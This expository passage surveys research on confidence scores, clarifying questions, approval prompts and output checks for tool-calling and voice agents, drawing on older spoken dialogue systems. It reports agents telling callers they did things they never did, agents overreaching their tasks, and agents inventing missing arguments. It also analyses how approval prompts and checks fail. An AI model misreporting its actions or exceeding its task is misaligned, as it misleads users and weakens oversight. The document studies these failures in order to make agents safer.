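Multiplying a language model's probabilities for the tokens in a tool call gives the probability of the whole call. Subramani and colleagues tested this probability as a confidence score on three small Llama models, using 750 requests covering 50 tools. They left out the formatting tokens, which appear in every call and made the score less accurate.

In their high-risk setting, an agent gained 1 for a correct call, lost 9 for a wrong one and got 0 for holding back, so it should act only when p is above 0.9. The table shows the average result per request. "Recalibrated" means that the researchers adjusted the token probability to match how often the model was right on other requests.

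| High-risk setting | Token probability | Recalibrated | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.323 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.579 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.528 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

When raw token probability was used to decide whether to act, every model did worse than an agent that never acted, because wrong calls too often had high probabilities. Recalibration removed the loss but did no better than never acting. The adjusted score accurately reflected the models' error rate, but it couldn't be used to identify calls that were safe enough to make.

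MICE, the researchers' own method, also looks inside the model. It reads a preliminary version of the call from each of the model's layers and measures how similar each version is to the final one. A classifier combines these similarities with the token probability to estimate whether the call is right. Only MICE made a profit in the high-risk setting, and it was very small. Judging by the low-risk results, Llama 3 8B got roughly 42% of its calls right, so a perfect confidence score would have earned it about 0.42 per request instead of 0.024.

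Recalibration often leaves the ranking of requests by confidence unchanged. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted a common type of adjustment to 22 combinations of model and task, and in every one, a higher raw score meant a higher adjusted score. An agent that asks about the least certain tenth of requests will therefore ask about the same ones before and after recalibration. If recalibration corrects a score of 0.97 to 0.85, the mistakes and correct answers that shared the old score will also share the new one, so the agent still can't separate them by score.

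### Other signals

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal activations could predict a wrong tool call before the model wrote it. They averaged the activations over a few example requests for each tool to get a typical pattern for that tool. When the activations for a new request were about equally close to two patterns, the model was more likely to make a wrong call. On the Berkeley function-calling benchmark, this measure predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, and on three of them it beat a score based on the first token.

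Even at 0.78, a wrong call looks safer than a right one in 22% of random pairs. The method also compares only tools, so it would give no warning if the agent chose the booking tool correctly but filled in the wrong day. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested regularly made errors in argument values and types. A strict schema would block the type errors, so wrong values most need a warning.

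Companies often don't give developers access to token probabilities or activations. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence, but what it reports may be misleading. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is right. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. After a long chain of reasoning, the model has already settled on an answer, so the probability of the final tokens can be close to 1 even if the reasoning was unsound.

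Stated confidence did better in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), which tested ways of getting both a label and a confidence score from a model. The stated scores were well calibrated without any adjustment. But these were classification tasks, which are more like choosing an intent than filling in a date, so the result may not carry over to complete tool calls.

Two scores from the same model can require different thresholds. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines Laya, a model that makes decisions such as choosing from a list. Laya returns the probability of its top choice and a second number, labelled "confidence", that measures how concentrated the probabilities are across all the options. On one set of questions, Laya was right 68.8% of the time. The top probability averaged 0.718, with a calibration error of 0.072, while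 "confidence" averaged 0.469, with a calibration error of 0.307.

The top probability and the "confidence" number ranked the answers almost equally well, so either could work with its own threshold. But a threshold set for one could lead to the wrong decision if applied to the other. When the banking assistant had to choose between three intents, the top probability was 0.84, but the "confidence" number would be about 0.52 by Laya's formula. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would act if it used the top probability and ask if it used the "confidence" number. The "confidence" number also depends on how many options there are, so adding a tool could change the agent's behaviour even if the threshold stayed the same.

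### Confidence after the mask

An output constraint makes confidence scores harder to interpret because masking changes the probabilities. In the sports example, blocking plain replies raised the balance tool's probability from 0.06 to 0.60 without any new evidence that the user wanted a balance. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) measured this effect in a model that recommends software services. Constrained decoding consistently lowered the entropy of the model's choices, so the probabilities were more concentrated and the model looked more certain.

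A developer can recover the model's original probabilities by running it over the generated tokens again without the mask. *Native Association* (2026) describes a system that reads sports players' shirt numbers from images under a grammar, then uses this second run to calculate the confidence for each field. The second run takes about 150 milliseconds, or a tenth of the generation time. For a short field such as a shirt number, the result is close to the model's original probability for that number.

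Confidence scores from constrained output can still rank answers well. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* reports that constrained JSON with a single letter for each label had the highest average AUROC of the methods tested, although its accuracy was lower. So the probabilities left after masking can be informative even though the mask has distorted their size.

The probability that the mask discards might also be a useful warning. When a model puts 0.90 on a reply that the constraint forbids, it may mean that no tool fits. But a large discarded share can also be harmless, as in the flight example, where the model interpreted the request correctly and the mask removed 0.35 only because the model might have written the passenger count as text. A warning based on the total would not separate formatting habits from real doubt, so it would probably work better if it used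 only the probability discarded at the point where the model chooses between a tool call and a plain reply.

Reddy and colleagues' method can already use this quantity to choose among several drafts, selecting the one for which the mask discarded the least probability. That shows which draft fits the format most naturally, but an agent also needs to know whether that draft is good enough to act on. No published work appears to have tested whether the discarded probability predicts wrong tool calls well enough for an agent to use it when deciding whether to ask the user.

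Developers can't easily try it either, because the decoder usually gives no sign of what it has blocked. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied cases in which a schema for the final answer also blocked the tokens that begin a tool call. The models' output fitted the schema but didn't show that they had been unable to use a tool, and finding the cause meant tracing the source code. The paper suggests that the software tell developers when this happens.

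### Choosing between more than two options

An agent can often do something other than act or ask. It might look up the user's existing booking, or hold a room without confirming it. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model, called a controller, to choose between four kinds of action: asking the user, looking something up, making a change that the agent can undo, and making one that it can't. For each option, the controller predicts the chance of success, the cost of the interaction and the risk of an irreversible change without the required authorisation. It then picks the option with the highest value of

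success − λ · cost − η · risk

where λ and η are weights that the developer sets.

Ordinary records of agents' work are poor training data for this because they include only the outcome of the action the agent took. The researchers therefore copied the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every available kind of action from each one, and let the agent finish the task each time. This gave them 3,115 outcomes to compare.

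The controller raised the overall score of a small agent, Qwen3-4B, by up to 0.0575 on the ToolSandbox benchmark. It also beat two decision rules adapted from other systems by about 0.15 and 0.14, though the complete systems might have done better than their rules alone. The improvement depended heavily on how often the controller stepped in. The best version returned control to the agent after picking the same kind of action three times in a row. The training data covered only the effect of stepping in once, not repeatedly.

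In 4.3% of the runs that began with a question, the agent still later made an unauthorised irreversible change, compared with 3.7% of the runs that began with an irreversible action. The two groups started from different situations, so the higher rate doesn't mean that asking was riskier.

### Confidence in a misheard request

All the language-model scores described here are based on the text the model received. If a recogniser has turned "Thursday" into "Tuesday", a booking for Tuesday is the right call for that text and should get a high score. Generating the call several times and checking for agreement would not help, because every attempt would start from the same wrong word.

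Most older dialogue systems considered only the speech recogniser's confidence. Schlangen's *Causes and Strategies for Requesting Clarification in Dialogue* argues that every stage that has to guess should produce a score, and that the system should combine the scores before it decides whether to accept, confirm or reject an interpretation. In one example, a British travel service can't tell whether a caller wants to go to Brighton or Boston by train. It can rule out Boston because no trains run there from Britain. This usually helps, but it would hide the problem if the caller really had asked for Boston.

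Language-model agents now need the opposite correction, since their scores leave out the recogniser's errors. Suppose the transcript has the right day 85% of the time, and the model makes the right call 99% of the time when the day is correct. If a wrong day always leads to a wrong booking, the booking is right with probability 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.84. This combined score is below the threshold of 0.95, although the language model's own score of 0.99 is above it.

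A developer without access to the recogniser's scores could instead calibrate the agent on recorded calls, checking each booking against what the caller wanted. The agent's average confidence would then match its accuracy. But if the language model is equally confident in good and bad transcripts, the adjusted score will be about 0.84 for every call. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would have to ask every caller to confirm the day, including the 84% whose bookings were already right.

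## Confirmation: how systems check their understanding and when the check fails

A system that can't distinguish its correct interpretations from its wrong ones can still check them with the user, who knows what they meant. Older dialogue systems did this in almost every call, and researchers recorded what callers did when the system had misheard them.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

An explicit confirmation is a direct question that checks a value before the system goes on. In one RoomLine call that Bohus quotes, the system asked, "Did you say 10 a.m.?" and the caller answered, "yes until noon". An implicit confirmation repeats the value inside the next prompt, so the caller can object if it is wrong. In another example from Bohus, a flight booking system says, "flying from Boston... where would you like to go?" and the caller replies, "no from Austin".

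An explicit question takes an extra turn, and callers soon tire of a system that asks one about every value. Implicit confirmation takes no extra time when the value is right, but if it is wrong, the caller has to choose between correcting it, answering the new question and trying to do both at once.

Developers therefore usually matched the check to the confidence score. These are the thresholds RoomLine used while Bohus collected his data, with illustrative prompts:

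| Confidence score | Action | Possible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Accept | "What time do you need the room?" |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Confirm implicitly | "Next Tuesday... what time do you need the room?" |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Confirm explicitly | "Did you say next Tuesday?" |
| Below 0.3 | Reject | "Can you please repeat that?" |

Choosing the type of confirmation by confidence score adds a quicker kind of question to the choice between acting and asking, but it also gives the weakest checks to the errors with the highest scores. RoomLine's score for the false "next Tuesday" fell between 0.5 and 0.8, a range that calls for only an implicit confirmation.

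### How callers respond to a wrong value

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied 120 calls to two Dutch systems that gave train times. In one call, the caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver. The system asked which day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller ignored the question about the day, gave a time of eight o'clock and repeated both stations. The system then changed the destination to Utrecht and assumed eight o'clock meant the morning.

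After two more attempts, the system asked, "So you want to travel from Eindhoven to Zutphen today at 20.00?" Everything except the destination was now right. The caller said no and repeated the whole request, but the system discarded all the values and asked for both stations again. Winsum, Utrecht and Zutphen all have stations, so a schema that listed every Dutch station would have accepted all three.

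Krahmer and colleagues sorted callers' replies by whether they contained a "yes", a "no" or neither. Bohus repeated the analysis on 449 RoomLine calls. The table covers only replies to the system's requests to confirm a wrong value.

| Reply to a wrong value | Explicit, Dutch trains | Explicit, RoomLine | Implicit, Dutch trains | Implicit, RoomLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "no" or similar | 57% | 72% | 15% | 33% |
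| Contains "yes" or similar | 6% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Neither | 37% | 27% | 85% | 61% |

Even after a yes-or-no question, a program that listened only for "no" would have missed more than a quarter of the problems. Many callers gave the right value instead, and some said "yes" to the part that was right, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". The Dutch figures for implicit confirmation come from only 29 wrong values, but RoomLine showed the same pattern with 229.

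The Dutch study can't show how often callers leave an error uncorrected, because Krahmer and colleagues excluded 44 replies from this analysis, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong value. Bohus kept such cases. He also counted what he called unplanned implicit confirmations, in which a prompt happened to mention a value, such as RoomLine's offer of rooms for Tuesday afternoon. The last row below is calculated from his counts.

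| RoomLine | Explicit | Implicit | Unplanned implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values mentioned | 1,438 | 783 | 3,182 |
| Wrong values | 279 | 229 | 457 |
| Wrong values that the caller tried to correct at once | 90% | 48% | 30% |
| Share of uncorrected values that were wrong | 2.4% | 17.6% | 10.5% |

Callers did not immediately correct about half of the errors after an implicit confirmation, but they later corrected most of the ones that mattered. Of the 118 errors they did not correct at once, 57 made no difference to the task, such as an unrequested whiteboard in a room that suited the caller anyway. Callers later corrected only two of those, compared with 47 of the 61 errors that did matter. The remaining 14 contributed directly to failed calls.

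This is reassuring for a system that acts only at the end of the call. If a system acts on each value as it arrives, a correction two turns later may come too late.

The more serious problem was that RoomLine took silence as agreement. If it detected no objection after an implicit confirmation, it raised the value's confidence score to 0.95, yet about one in six of the values that callers did not correct were wrong. A failed check could therefore do more harm than no check, because the system then treated the wrong value as settled.

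### Corrections that the system mishears

When a caller does object, the system has to understand the objection. The caller who said "yes until noon" had confirmed the start time and added an end time, but the recogniser returned "guest until one" with a confidence score of 0.87. Another caller rejected an implicit confirmation with "I need a different time", which the recogniser transcribed as "can you details time". A third said "no not Monday, Friday", and the recogniser returned "about Monday Thursday". After explicit confirmations of wrong values, 72% of callers' replies contained a "no" or similar, but only 61% of the recogniser's transcripts did.

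Recognition was especially poor after an error. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study by Levow in which the recogniser got 16% of utterances wrong after a correct recognition and 44% after an incorrect one. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, 2006) identifies one likely reason from 152 calls to TOOT, an American train information system. Callers made corrections louder, longer and higher in pitch than other utterances. Human listeners thought 52% of corrections sounded exaggerated, compared with 12% of other turns.

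Exaggeration was only part of the problem, because the recogniser also got 52% of the ordinary-sounding corrections wrong. The average error rose with each attempt, from 0.43 for a caller's first correction of a mistake to 0.57 for the second and 0.63 for the third. *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems* (Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg, 2000), an earlier paper on the same system, reports that TOOT misrecognised corrections more often than other turns but was no more likely to reject them. The extra errors therefore tended to become misunderstandings.

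Litman and colleagues also compared versions of TOOT. Callers made an average of 1.3 corrections per task when the system confirmed explicitly, 4.6 when it confirmed implicitly and 7.1 when it did not confirm at all. The implicit version needed fewer turns than the explicit one (11.7 against 13.4), but callers rated it lower (24 out of 40 against 31.25). Confirmation doesn't explain all of the explicit version's advantage, because that version also kept control of the conversation and accepted only answers to its specific questions, which made recognition easier.

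Current recognisers make far fewer errors and may handle emphatic speech better. But repair is still unreliable, as the SpeechGym agent's remaining failures after training showed.

### Updating beliefs after the reply

Bohus replaced RoomLine's simple rules with a statistical model that estimated, after each reply, how likely the value was to be right. The model used the earlier confidence score, any "yes", "no" or new value in the reply, and how often RoomLine had been right when it recognised that value before. The table shows how often the system treated a wrong value as right or a right one as wrong.

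| Values misjudged | Explicit | Implicit | Unplanned implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 30.8% | 30.3% | 15.2% |
| After the reply, simple rules | 16.5% | 26.1% | 14.9% |
| After the reply, simple rule with a perfect transcript | 4.1% | 18.3% | 12.4% |
| After the reply, statistical model | 4.4% | 14.0% | 9.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to current systems because it removes speech recognition errors from the reply. Explicit confirmation then resolved nearly all the doubt, but implicit confirmation still left 18.3% of values misjudged, largely because many callers had not objected. Better recognition makes explicit confirmation much more reliable, but it can't help when callers don't object to an error. After implicit confirmations, the statistical model was more accurate than judgments based on the perfect transcript because it could also use context, such as which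 values RoomLine often confused.

To find out whether this helped callers, Bohus had 40 non-native speakers of English use RoomLine, half with the old rules and half with the model. He excluded one who had misunderstood most of the tasks. The two versions were otherwise identical. Callers completed 81.3% of tasks with the model and 73.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). But some callers were much harder to recognise than others. Once Bohus accounted for each call's word error rate, the effect was clearer (p = 0.01). His formula was

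log(P(success) / P(failure)) = 2.085 − 0.049 · W + 0.681 · M

where W is the word error rate in per cent and M is 1 with the model and 0 without it. At a word error rate of 30%, the model raises the predicted success rate from about 64% to 78%. Without the model, the recogniser would have had to cut its error rate to 16% to achieve the same result. Successful calls also took about 10% fewer turns.

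At a word error rate of 8%, which is within the range of current recognisers, the formula predicts a smaller rise, from about 84% to 91%. This estimate is less certain because Bohus chose callers whose speech was hard for the system to recognise. The experiment is still good evidence that a system can reduce the harm from upstream errors without changing its list of actions.

### Recovering from a non-understanding

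After a non-understanding, the system has no value to confirm and needs another way to continue. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) compares ten such methods. In half of the experiment, RoomLine chose one of the ten at random whenever it failed to understand a caller. The table shows how often it correctly understood the caller's next turn.

| What RoomLine did | Next turn understood |
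|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explained the state of the booking and gave sample answers | 58.5% |
| Apologised and gave sample answers | 56.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Explained what it was asking and gave sample answers | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question in a longer form | 37.7% |
| Said only that it might not have understood | 35.7% |
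| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three could be due to chance, but the gap between moving on and asking the caller to repeat is large. A caller who repeats the same words, often in a more frustrated voice, gives the recogniser the same problem again.

This measure leaves out a drawback of moving on. If RoomLine failed to understand whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it stopped asking and suggested a particular room. The caller's next answer might be clear, but the system still would not know which size they preferred. That matters little when the caller can turn the room down, but it would matter more if the system had missed the words "only if it's free to cancel".

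People also tend to move on. Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), had eight people guide eight others around a simulated campus. The guides couldn't hear the users and instead read the output of a speech recogniser that got about 42% of the words wrong. Words with lower confidence scores appeared in lighter grey. The guides often failed to understand an utterance but seldom misunderstood one, because they were good at telling when the text was unreliable.

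After a non-understanding, the guides were about equally likely to give more directions, signal the problem or ask a question about the task, such as "Do you see a wooden house in front of you?" Only the task questions led to better understanding of the next utterance. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a thesis chapter on the same experiment, includes an exchange in which a user said "Yes I have" and the recogniser returned "what heard". The guide repeated the question, got "what has" and then asked what else the user could see.

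Users generally believed that the guides almost always understood them. How often the guides failed to understand had no measurable effect on how well users thought they had done, but users felt less successful when the guides admitted more of these failures. The experiment was small, and the guides chose their own responses, so they may have asked about the task when they had already understood part of the utterance. Asking about the task instead of admitting a failure is also risky in other settings. A guide who asks about a wooden house is checking a guess against something the user can see, but a user who thinks the system has understood has no reason to repeat a condition it missed.

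Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander (2012), in *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System*, tested similar methods with 58 people and a simulated museum guide. When the guide failed to understand a question, it might offer more information about the exhibit or pretend that it had forgotten to mention something. People rated communication as better when the guide used a mixture of such responses than when it asked them to repeat themselves. A museum visitor loses little if the guide offers an interesting fact instead of an answer, but an agent that hides that it has not understood a request may make the wrong booking.

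### Clarifying questions from language-model agents

A language model agent can confirm implicitly by restating the request before it acts, as in "I'll look for rooms on Tuesday." It can also ask a clarifying question to get a missing detail or to have the user choose between interpretations. Recent studies suggest that models are poor at judging when to ask and what to ask about.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models given an incomplete request often settle on one interpretation and answer confidently. When prompted to ask for clarification, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. Liu and colleagues cite two benchmarks with related results. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents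 tended to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them. Similarly, a weaker model in MIST guessed at ambiguous commands.

Asking the user questions does not guarantee success either. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from the instructions for long tasks and let agents question a simulated user who could supply all the missing details. The agents still performed worse than they did with complete instructions. A language model reviewed their questions and found that the most common fault was combining several questions in one. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of runs overall and 48% of runs on failed tasks. Harder tasks may lead both to too few questions and to failure, so this doesn't prove that more questions would have prevented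 the failures.

On software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions. The paper's model, CLARITI, learned to ask about details that affected the result and that a user could be expected to know. It matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter more than the number. But the users were simulated here too, and a real person might answer the fifth question less carefully than the first.

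Li and colleagues train models to ask better questions by measuring how much each reply helps. During training, a separate, fixed model calculates

gain = log P(right answer | request and reply) − log P(right answer | request)

Suppose this model gives the right booking a probability of 0.20 from the request alone. If the agent asks "Which day?" and the reply raises the probability to 0.90, the gain is about 1.5. If it asks "Can you tell me more?" and the reply raises the probability only to 0.22, the gain is about 0.1. The agent learns when to ask from a second reward, which uses labels marking the ambiguous requests.

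None of this helps much when a misheard request still looks complete, as when "Thursday" is heard as "Tuesday", because the agent has no reason to ask. An agent can also wait for a problem to appear. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a tool call fails because information is missing, and the agent then asks the user for it. But a valid booking for the wrong day succeeds, so the agent never asks.

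### Approval prompts

An approval prompt, which requires the user to allow a particular tool call before a program carries it out, is the closest current equivalent of explicit confirmation. Developers usually attach it to a kind of action, such as deleting files or sending messages, so it can appear even when the agent is not uncertain. The user then has a chance to catch a misunderstanding that the agent would not have asked about.

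The drawback is the number of prompts. If an agent is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 prompts are for correct actions, and the user has to stay alert for the other one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, because approving each action could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, and some reports involved both problems. Because the sample contains only reported problems, it can't show how often approval prompts work.

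Users also approve actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which people wrote rules in advance for what an agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 told the agent to ask. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. Users had approved 133 of them when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically. The system blocked less overreach than one that had no such rules and relied on human approval throughout.

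The figure of 133 out of 148 leaves out the actions that users refused, so it is not an approval rate. It also concerns agents that did too much, not agents that misread a request. The paper suggests that repeated prompts could wear users down over longer periods, but the experiment did not measure this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. This is an interpretation of how people work, and the study did not count wrong actions approved by habit. No published experiment appears to have measured how often people approve a well-formed tool call that contains a misheard or misread value.

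Developers have responded by reducing the number of prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in its Claude Code programming tool partly to reduce approval fatigue, and other tools let users approve a kind of action for a whole session. Session approval can be a reasonable way to decide what an agent may do, but it can't confirm the agent's interpretation of later requests, because the user gives it before those requests and their values exist.

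Refusing an action does not always solve the problem either. The same study notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies permission. If the user can only choose "allow" or "deny", the agent learns from a denial that something is wrong, but not whether it is the day, the room or the whole idea. The Dutch train system had a similar difficulty when it discarded three correct details because one was wrong. A prompt that lets the user change a single value would avoid this.

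### What the user has to see

A confirmation can catch an error only if the user sees or hears something that would have been different if the system had understood correctly. Suppose an agent has misheard "next Thursday" as "next Tuesday" and is about to book a room for June 9, 2026. The developer could show the user any of these prompts:

| Approval prompt | What reveals the error |
|---|---|
| "Allow the agent to use `book_room`?" | Nothing, because the prompt would be the same for Thursday |
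| "Allow `book_room` with date 2026-06-09?" | The date, if the user works out which day it falls on |
| "Book a room for Tuesday, June 9, from 2 to 4 p.m.?" | The word "Tuesday" |

All three prompts can precede the same valid call. The first checks whether the agent may book rooms, which was never in doubt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a similar problem with commands. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is also approving whatever code the file contains, without being shown what it will change.

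The developer should also generate the confirmation prompt from the arguments in the tool call. If the language model writes a separate summary, the summary may describe the request correctly while the call contains something else. In τ-Voice, for example, an agent told a caller that it had updated an address when it had made no tool call.

Some values need more than plain repetition. On a poor telephone line, a caller may hear "fifty Oak Street" as "fifteen", so the agent would do better to say "five zero". Few people would notice one wrong digit in an order number, but most would notice the wrong product or delivery address, so it helps to look up the order first and read those details back.

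## What stays safe when the misunderstanding comes first

When an agent has misunderstood a request and the user hasn't noticed, the only safeguards left are those around the action. One is the output constraint, and developers can add others, such as a program that inspects each tool call before it runs, a spending limit or an undo period. Some of these additions can detect a valid but wrong action, while others only limit the harm it does.

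### What an output check has to go on

A simple argument suggests that no output check can catch a misunderstanding:

1. The check receives the proposed action and the system's record of the request, such as a transcript or a dialogue state.
2. Two different requests can produce the same record and the same action.
3. A check gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.
4. If the action is right for one request and wrong for the other, the check will therefore pass both or block both, unless it has information from somewhere else.

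Suppose 100 callers book a room and the recogniser returns "Tuesday" each time, but 15 of them said "Thursday". The agent proposes the same booking in every call. Passing them all lets through 15 wrong bookings, while a check that blocks them all also stops the 85 right ones. Blocking some at random doesn't help, because it stops the same proportion of right and wrong bookings.

The first premise is true of many checks, and some have even less to work with. A mask has only the schema and the output so far. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulated environment for testing tool calls, which adds a language model to check whether the arguments are plausible. This model receives the tool call and its schema, and it accepts uncertain cases. It could reject a clock hour of 40, but it has no way to check whether the caller said 15 Oak Street or 50. A small pilot in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*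 (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) likewise found that schemas reduced misuse of a tool's interface but not calls with the wrong meaning. However, the pilot tested only one model, which never completed a task.

An experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows how much a check depends on the information it has. Gurram replaced one argument in a model's first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London or a date 180 days later, before running the call. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when measured by a program with access to the correct data. A panel of three language models judged the same runs with only a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and its judgments showed a rise of 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Some of the larger rise was inevitable because the program counted any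 uncorrected argument as an error, but those calls were in fact wrong.

The first premise fails if the check has access to the user's original words. When a customer types an order for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, a second model can compare that message with the tool call and notice that the call puts avocado in both. The second model might misread the message in the same way, but the message still contains the evidence of the error. Once a speech recogniser has turned "Thursday" into "Tuesday", the transcript contains no such evidence, although the recording may. A second recogniser could add information if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

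A fuller record also makes the second premise true less often. If the recogniser passes on its alternatives, a clear "Tuesday" produces a different record from a "Tuesday" that might have been "Thursday". But callers can use the same words for different requests. "Next Thursday" can mean this week or the week after, and even a perfect recording won't show which one the caller meant.

The third premise is safe enough to accept. A language model used as a check may answer differently from one run to the next, but that variation does not depend on what the user meant. The argument is therefore sound for a check that has only the record and the action. The practical question is how often a developer can give the check more information than that.

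### Information from outside the request

The extra information can help without being conclusive. Suppose the room-booking check can also read the caller's calendar. Of the callers who want Tuesday, 2% have a trip marked for that day, perhaps because they are booking for colleagues. Of those who want Thursday, 20% have a trip marked for Tuesday. In the 100 calls above, the calendar would conflict with about 1.7 right bookings and 3 wrong ones. A conflict therefore raises the chance that the booking is wrong from 15% to about 64%, which justifies asking the caller. But the check would still miss 12 of the 15 wrong bookings.

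Agents don't always use the information they have. Gurram's experiment altered tool calls, so a user might ask about London and the tool would return the weather in Manchester. The agent could have noticed the mismatch, yet in runs where the altered call returned no error, the rate of wrong answers was 44.7 percentage points higher than in matching runs without the alteration. Most of the models tested are now old, and the tools were simulated.

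The user is usually the best source of independent information. But on the phone, users can check only what the agent tells them, which may not match what it did. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents on 3,300 simulated calls to a bank about credit cards. A language model graded each call by comparing the conversation with the tool calls and the database rows they returned. The grader did not query the database again at the end.

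The researchers found at least 27 mismatches between what agents said and what they did, spread across ten of the eleven agents. The count is conservative because it includes only failures where the grader's explanation mentioned the mismatch. In 14 of the 27, the agent claimed to have done something for which there was no tool evidence. In one call, an agent told the caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one. These mismatches are a small part of the problem, since agents failed to complete the task in more than a third of the calls.

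Callers can be wrong about the outcome far more often than that. In Meyer and colleagues' follow-up, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a simulated caller made two to four requests to an electricity company, sometimes with a television or other noise in the background. The caller considered its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed the benchmark's checks. A caller who hears "your payment is recorded" can't tell whether the agent recorded the right amount. Real customers might discover the mistake on their next bill, but the simulation didn't cover that.

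### A misheard order code and a misheard amount

How much a database lookup helps depends on the kind of value. Suppose a caller wants to cancel an order and reads out its six-character code, in which each character is a letter or a digit. There are 36⁶ possible codes, or about 2.2 billion. If the shop has 100,000 live orders, a random wrong code matches one of them about once in 22,000 times. Nearly every mishearing would then make the lookup fail, turning a misunderstanding into a non-understanding, which the agent can detect before it cancels anything.

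A recogniser is more likely to confuse "B" with "D" than with "W", so the wrong code often differs from the right one in a single character. This makes no difference if the shop issues its codes at random, because a code that resembles a live one is no more likely than any other to be live. But if the shop numbers its orders in sequence, a mistake in any of the last three characters would usually match another customer's order. Those characters have 46,656 possible combinations, so 100,000 consecutive codes include every combination at least twice.

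The shop can still catch most of these errors by checking that the order belongs to the caller's account. That check fails if the caller placed two orders a few seconds apart, or if the agent has also identified the wrong caller. The shop could also make the sixth character a check character, calculated from the other five so that changing any one character makes the code invalid. This would catch every single-character mishearing, even with consecutive orders, and leave about 60 million usable codes.

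Suppose the caller asks for a $15 refund and the agent mishears it as $50. The order exists, it belongs to the caller, and $50 is a normal refund, so no lookup fails. Dates have the same weakness, because almost any misheard date is still a real date.

A developer can sometimes catch a misunderstanding by having the system compare two pieces of information. If the agent asks for both the weekday and the date, mishearing "Thursday, June 11" as "Tuesday, June 11" produces a contradiction, since June 11, 2026 is a Thursday. Similarly, a rule that a refund can't exceed the price paid would block a mistaken $50 refund on a $30 order, but not on a $60 order.

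*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this contrast in programming agents by comparing ways to specify where a file needs editing. An agent can quote the text it wants to replace. Like a wrong random order code, a wrong quotation probably matches nothing, so the edit fails visibly. An agent can also give a line number, but like a wrong amount, a wrong line number is usually accepted because it points to some other real line. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error. A method that located the text and verified it before editing made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

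A failed lookup is useful only if the database reports it clearly. Li and Guo (2026) point out in *SilentProbe* that an agent often can't distinguish a search that found nothing from one the server couldn't interpret. They sent deliberately altered requests to live commercial services from 27 companies. When the altered value broke a rule that software could check, all 111 requests returned a proper error, but when the rule appeared only in the written documentation, 44 of 61 requests failed silently.

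Agents detected only 12% of those silent failures and repaired none, and in 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that nothing existed. Listing the permitted terms in the schema reduced the failures from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. A tighter schema therefore works well when the problem is a term the server doesn't recognise. It would not prevent the refund error, because the server accepts both $15 and $50.

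### Wrong actions in 290 reports of file damage

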